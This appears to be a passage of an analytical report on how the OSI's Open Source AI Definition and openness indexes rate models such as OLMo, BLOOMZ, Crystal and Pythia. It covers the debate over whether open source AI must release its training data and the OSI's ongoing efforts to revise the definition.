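BLOOMZ ranks third on the European Open Source AI Index, one place above OLMo, even though BLOOM failed the OSI's check because of its license. The index's BLOOMZ entry lists both Apache 2.0 and BigScience's RAIL license, which forbids certain uses. The raters found that the developers had released the training data and documented it in detail. Licensing is only one of the index's 12 criteria, so strong grades on the others can make up for a restrictive license, which the OSI's definition does not allow.

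Artificial Analysis' points can also rank a model that fails the OSI's test above one that passes. Suppose a developer copied OLMo's release but banned some uses of the weights. The model would fail the OSI's test but still score 83 or 78, after losing one or two points for its license. Another developer might release the weights and all the training code under Apache 2.0 and fully describe a set of medical records that it could not share. That model could pass the OSI's test, but it would get only 1 of the 6 points for data and at most 13 of 18 overall, or 72.

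A total score also does not show which parts of a release are missing. Ai2's Tülu, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranks 33rd on the European index, 56 places above Llama 3.1. Ai2 documented its own fine-tuning well but could not publish Meta's pretraining data. Fietje, built on Microsoft's Phi-2, ranks 18th even though Phi-2 failed the OSI's check. Good documentation of the last stage alone would not meet the OSI's data information requirement. Artificial Analysis addresses this problem more directly because it can limit a model's grades when its base model has a restrictive license or little disclosure.

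The sharpest disagreement seems to be over LLM360's Crystal. It passed the OSI's check in 2024 under the name CrystalCoder, but ranks 111th on the European index, just above Llama 3.3, probably because its entry is faulty. The European Open Source AI Index's *Crystal* page lists Crystal as the base model but "Llama2" as the source of its data and weights, and leaves the training code and most of the documentation blank. LLM360 had announced Crystal as a model trained in the open and committed to publishing its data, code and checkpoints.

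The founders' original tracker had a similar error, listing Llama as the base of LLM360's AmberChat instead of LLM360's own Amber. LLM360 pointed this out in a Hugging Face discussion. It had also just released its training code. The tracker's maintainers updated the entry and reported that AmberChat was now in second place. A corrected Crystal entry might rise a long way too.

The OSI's result for Crystal is not strong evidence either, because LLM360 reviewed its own model. An independent reviewer would have to check what LLM360 released before Crystal could show a real conflict between the two approaches, as BLOOM does.

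## Does OLMo show that open source AI should require released training data?

Openness rankings give Ai2 credit for publishing OLMo's training text. The OSI's definition does not require this, since a detailed description of the data is enough. Critics consider that rule too weak, and OLMo helps their case because it is a working model that anyone can study together with its data. But OLMo cannot settle the dispute, because it meets both the OSI's rule and most versions of the critics' rule.

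### Why critics want the data itself

In October 2024, shortly before the OSI released version 1.0, Mo Zhou, who had been a member of the OSI's Llama 2 workgroup, wrote to a mailing list of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux. The OSI had based its original software definition on Debian's guidelines. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (Zhou, 2024), he argued that withheld training data is a "dataset barrier protecting the monopoly" of the first developer. Others can build on the finished model, but they cannot inspect how it was made or produce a corrected version.

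Zhou's example is a model that starts to deliver advertisements. If an ordinary open source program showed pop-up ads, a programmer could delete the code for them and rebuild the program. Zhou thought that only the original developer could make the equivalent fix to a model with hidden training data. This is somewhat overstated, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to stop it from advertising. But without the data, they could not find out which documents had taught it to advertise, so they would have trouble telling whether they had removed the behavior or only suppressed it.

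Years earlier, Zhou had drafted an unofficial machine learning policy for Debian that used the term "ToxicCandy" for models released under an open source license but with hidden training data. He now asked whether Debian's members should vote on the question instead of leaving it to the staff who review each package.

Zhou also made a scientific argument in the OSI's forum. If a researcher changes a published training method but also has to use different data, nobody can tell which change made the model better. With OLMo, an outside team can avoid this problem by testing a new method on the same data, as Ai2 itself did with Olmo Hybrid.

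Zhou was replying to Sam Johnston, the critic who had recounted the workgroup votes. *The Missing Third Leg* (Johnston) used OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper to show what is lost when a developer releases code and weights without data. OpenAI had published a list of links to outside sources and one file of subtitles from a television show, a tiny part of the training material. Johnston compared the OSI's draft to freeware, which people may run and share but cannot study or change because they receive only the finished program.

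He described Whisper as exactly the kind of system the OSI wanted to certify, but it would probably fail the OSI's definition. The definition requires the code that prepared the data, which by his own account OpenAI had also withheld. It also requires a full description of the data, and a list of links is far less than that. The example is a stronger argument against open-weight releases than against the OSI's rule.

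*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), has since given the critics a better example. It praises a study in which researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorized and forgot it. The OSI says the study was possible only because Ai2 released Olmo as open source AI. But the researchers used the full training dataset and the checkpoints, and the OSI's definition of open source AI requires neither, so a developer could meet the definition and still leave researchers unable to do this experiment.

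Some critics would not disqualify a model for withholding its training data. In Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's European index, withholding data only lowers a model's score. Johnston and the OSI both wanted a single cutoff but disagreed about where to put it.

### Why the OSI accepts a description

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues first that training data is not the equivalent of source code. Its FAQ contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People write the kernel, and anyone can reliably rebuild it from its source, whereas a model's behavior emerges from training that even its developers struggle to repeat exactly. The OSI concludes that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data.

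That argument is reasonable for modifying a model, for example by fine-tuning, but weaker for studying one, which is also among the four freedoms. The OSI itself says that open data "provides the best way to enable users to study the system."

The OSI also cites its workgroups, which ranked the code for training and data processing above the data, and says the validation phase confirmed their result. Neither is strong evidence. Johnston disputed the vote count, and the reviewers checked only whether components were available. The ranking does have some expert support. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, endorsed the definition and called data processing "the primary driver of model quality," in a statement reproduced in *What's Open Source AI?*

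The legal argument is stronger. The Open Source Initiative pointed out in its 2025 report that EU copyright law lets developers train on copyrighted works but does not let them republish those works. Patients may agree to let developers use their records to build a medical system without agreeing to have those records published. Communities may protect Indigenous knowledge through arrangements that are incompatible with open licenses.

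Copyright law also differs between countries, so a work can be in the public domain in one and protected in another. The OSI gives the example of Italy's state copyright on the statue of David. A developer may be confident that American fair use rules allow it to use some material, but unable to promise someone abroad that they can use it too. Large datasets also inevitably contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI does not think a model should lose its open source status when that material is discovered.

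The OSI argues that a definition allowing only open data would confine open source AI to a small niche while closed competitors trained on everything else. Under the OSI's rule, a user can take a model's code and data description, leave out the data that nobody may share, and train a new version on the rest. Other organizations can set stricter standards on top of the definition, as some do for ordinary open source software.

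Johnston accepted part of this. He thought requiring open licenses for all training data would be too restrictive, and asked only that people be able to access the data when they train a model. Another participant in the thread described a developer who trains a model on satellite images they have no right to redistribute. The developer releases everything else and gives exact steps for downloading the images from a government server. This model would qualify as open source under Johnston's rule as long as the server was running, and under the OSI's rule because it was trained on public data.

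The two sides therefore disagree mainly about data that outsiders could never get, such as medical records, and data that later disappears.

### Ai2's researchers did not ask for a stricter rule

Writing in Interconnects in 2024, Nathan Lambert, then on the OLMo team, defended the position on data in the OSI's draft 0.0.9 as a compromise that would not please everyone. He argued that a workable definition of open source AI cannot require developers to do things with data that might be illegal. He also pointed out that datasets change after a model is finished. If a developer has to remove someone's personal information from a public dataset to comply with European privacy law, the published version no longer matches the data the model was trained on.

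Lambert also worried about developers who disclose their training data. Journalists had recently criticized technology companies for training on YouTube captions in the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, and he expected open developers to face the legal and cultural consequences because only they would say clearly what they had used. A strict rule would let these developers call their models open source, but it would not protect them from lawsuits.

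This was a researcher's newsletter, not an official statement, although Lambert said he wrote it partly to bring Ai2's strategy up to date with the draft. He credited most of the article to a conversation with Liang, Yacine Jernite, and EleutherAI's Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, so the similar views at Ai2 and EleutherAI are not entirely independent.

The Open Source Initiative's list of supporters at the launch of version 1.0 includes EleutherAI and LLM360, but not Ai2. It also includes Stefano Zacchiroli as an individual, though he had voted to require training data for studying and modifying a model.

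EleutherAI and LLM360, which had both published their own training data, thus supported a definition that does not require others to publish theirs. EleutherAI had a direct interest in the outcome because a stricter rule might have excluded Pythia. LLM360 had less at stake because Amber would have qualified anyway.

### Two rules applied to five models

The table compares the OSI's rule with a rule that developers must publicly release all their training data. The results in the first column come from the OSI's 2024 checks, which used earlier drafts of the definition.

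| Model | Description of the data is enough | All data must be available |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Passes | Passes |
| Amber | Passes | Passes |
| Pythia | Passes | Passed at first, fails now |
| Mixtral | Fails | Fails |
| Llama 2 | Fails | Fails |

Four of the five models get the same result under both rules. Ai2 and LLM360 published their data, so OLMo and Amber pass. Mistral and Meta neither published their data nor described it in enough detail, so Mixtral and Llama 2 fail. These four results therefore give no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

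Pythia is different because it met both rules until its training dataset, the Pile, was taken down. EleutherAI had assembled the Pile from many smaller collections and made it public. One of the collections was Books3, the set of copyrighted books whose value Lambert had suggested measuring with OLMo. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, demanded the removal of Books3, and the Pile's hosts stopped distributing the Pile. The OSI described the Pile as "legally challenged in the US" when it explained why it was using Pythia to test its draft.

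Under a rule that training data must remain available, Pythia stopped being open source when its data could no longer be downloaded, even though its weights, code and documentation had not changed and EleutherAI had not decided to hide anything. Johnston accepted this consequence and compared such a model to a Linux distribution whose source code server has gone down. He proposed a machine-readable list of files so that software could keep checking whether the data was still there.

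The comparison is imperfect because the license for a Linux distribution lets anyone with a copy of the source code put it on another server. Nobody has the same permission for the books in the Pile, so Pythia might never regain its open source status. But a researcher who starts today cannot simply download Pythia's training text and search it, and would learn little from the label "open source" about whether their study is possible.

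The OSI anticipated this problem for what it calls public data, acknowledging that links break and files vanish. It requires a description of the data partly so that a record remains when they do. None of the OSI's reviewers tried to build a substantially equivalent model from a description of the Pile, so it is unknown whether a skilled person could.

The result for Pythia also depends on when the rule is applied. If developers only had to make their data available at release, Pythia would pass both tests, and the two tests would give the same result for all five models. The critics would then need to decide whether a model can keep its label after its data is no longer available.

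A third rule would require every document in the training data to have an open license. OLMo would fail this rule because ODC-BY covers Dolma as a collection, not the web pages inside it. Critics who use OLMo as their model of openness therefore cannot also insist on this rule. EleutherAI has since released the Common Pile, which the Open Source Initiative listed in 2025 among the "more truly open" training datasets. The Common Pile gives developers a safer starting point for new models but does not restore access to the text used to train Pythia.

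### How far OLMo's example extends

OLMo shows that a developer can release a capable language model with its training data, which the OSI never denied. The OSI objects that requiring this would shut out too many other developers, so it matters how many of them can do what Ai2 did.

Ai2 is a nonprofit, which gives it less reason than a company to keep its data from competitors. Other fully open projects have had public support. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Commercial developers have weaker incentives to be this open. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cites Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. NVIDIA has released much, but not all, of the data for its Nemotron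 models.

Mozilla also examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for." If so, all sixteen would fail even the OSI's weaker rule, and requiring the data itself would not change their status. The finding needs some caution, because the note to Mozilla's chart lists the ten points of the OSI's older software definition, which do not mention training data. Still, it suggests that the OSI's rule is not easy for prominent developers to meet.

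Model size is a less direct obstacle. No OLMo model has more than 32 billion parameters, but a developer can train a larger one on the same published text. Most of the expense is computing, so the lack of a larger OLMo model is better evidence of Ai2's limited budget than of developers' inability to release their data.

Copyright is the more serious limit. Most of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, and Lambert was already worried in 2024 about a dispute between that archive and the New York Times over copyrighted articles. If a rights holder forced Dolma offline, OLMo, like Pythia, would still pass under the OSI's rule but fail under a rule that the data must remain available. Ai2 has been able to publish Dolma so far, but that does not show that every developer could safely publish a similar collection in every country.

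OLMo is also a poor guide for fields where the data is private. Ai2 trained it on web pages, code, books and academic papers, most of which people could already read. A hospital that wants to release a diagnostic model cannot release its patients' records the way Ai2 released its training data. A company that withholds ordinary web text for commercial reasons does not have that excuse, and the critics' argument is strongest against such companies.

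### Proposals for revising the definition

Some critics suggested two labels instead of one. Johnston proposed names such as "Open Source AI Lite" for models without released data, following the example of the weaker version of the GPL, a free software license. Shuji Sado, who has long translated and explained the OSI's definitions in Japan, thought it unfair that models built on fully published datasets should share a label with models whose developers disclosed only the minimum. With two labels, OLMo and a medical model could both qualify, and users would know which one came with its data.

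The OSI has resisted this kind of grading. At two conferences in 2025, Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, argued that a system either meets the threshold for open source or does not. He noted that Linux and BSD, another family of operating systems, have very different licenses but are both open source.

A smaller change would be to add the duty to share open data to the definition itself, since it so far appears only in the OSI's FAQ. This would stop developers from withholding data they are free to publish, without excluding hospitals. It would not resolve the harder question of copyrighted web text.

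The OSI began discussing a revision of its definition within a year of releasing version 1.0. An October 2025 conference session, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was to include an update on recommendations to the OSI's board for "clear and actionable steps toward an updated version." In 2026 the OSI set up a two-year fellowship with Duke University and chose Gabriel Toscano as the first fellow. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* says the work will include workshops on the definition's impact and on "potential updates or revisions." Feedback had persuaded the OSI that it needed a broader program of research and policy work that included the definition.

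After the Linux Foundation's Open Source Summit in May 2026, RedMonk's *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026) reported that there was still no consensus on data licenses, or even on which organization should decide which ones are acceptable. The analyst firm considered data licensing far more complicated than code licensing.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) held its first salon on the future of its open source AI definition in Raleigh on October 21, 2026, and scheduled another in Barcelona for October 27. It invited a small group of experts to the Raleigh meeting and asked them not to share the registration link (*Open Source AI Salon*, 2026). Discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The OSI wants participants to speak candidly and identify where they agree and disagree. Private meetings may help with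 that, but they are unlikely to satisfy people who thought the 2024 process was not transparent enough.

The OSI published accounts of the salons in November. On December 1 it published *ATO 2026* (Open Source Initiative, 2026), about a talk by Toscano on the state of open source AI. The OSI's website still listed version 1.0 as the definition that day.
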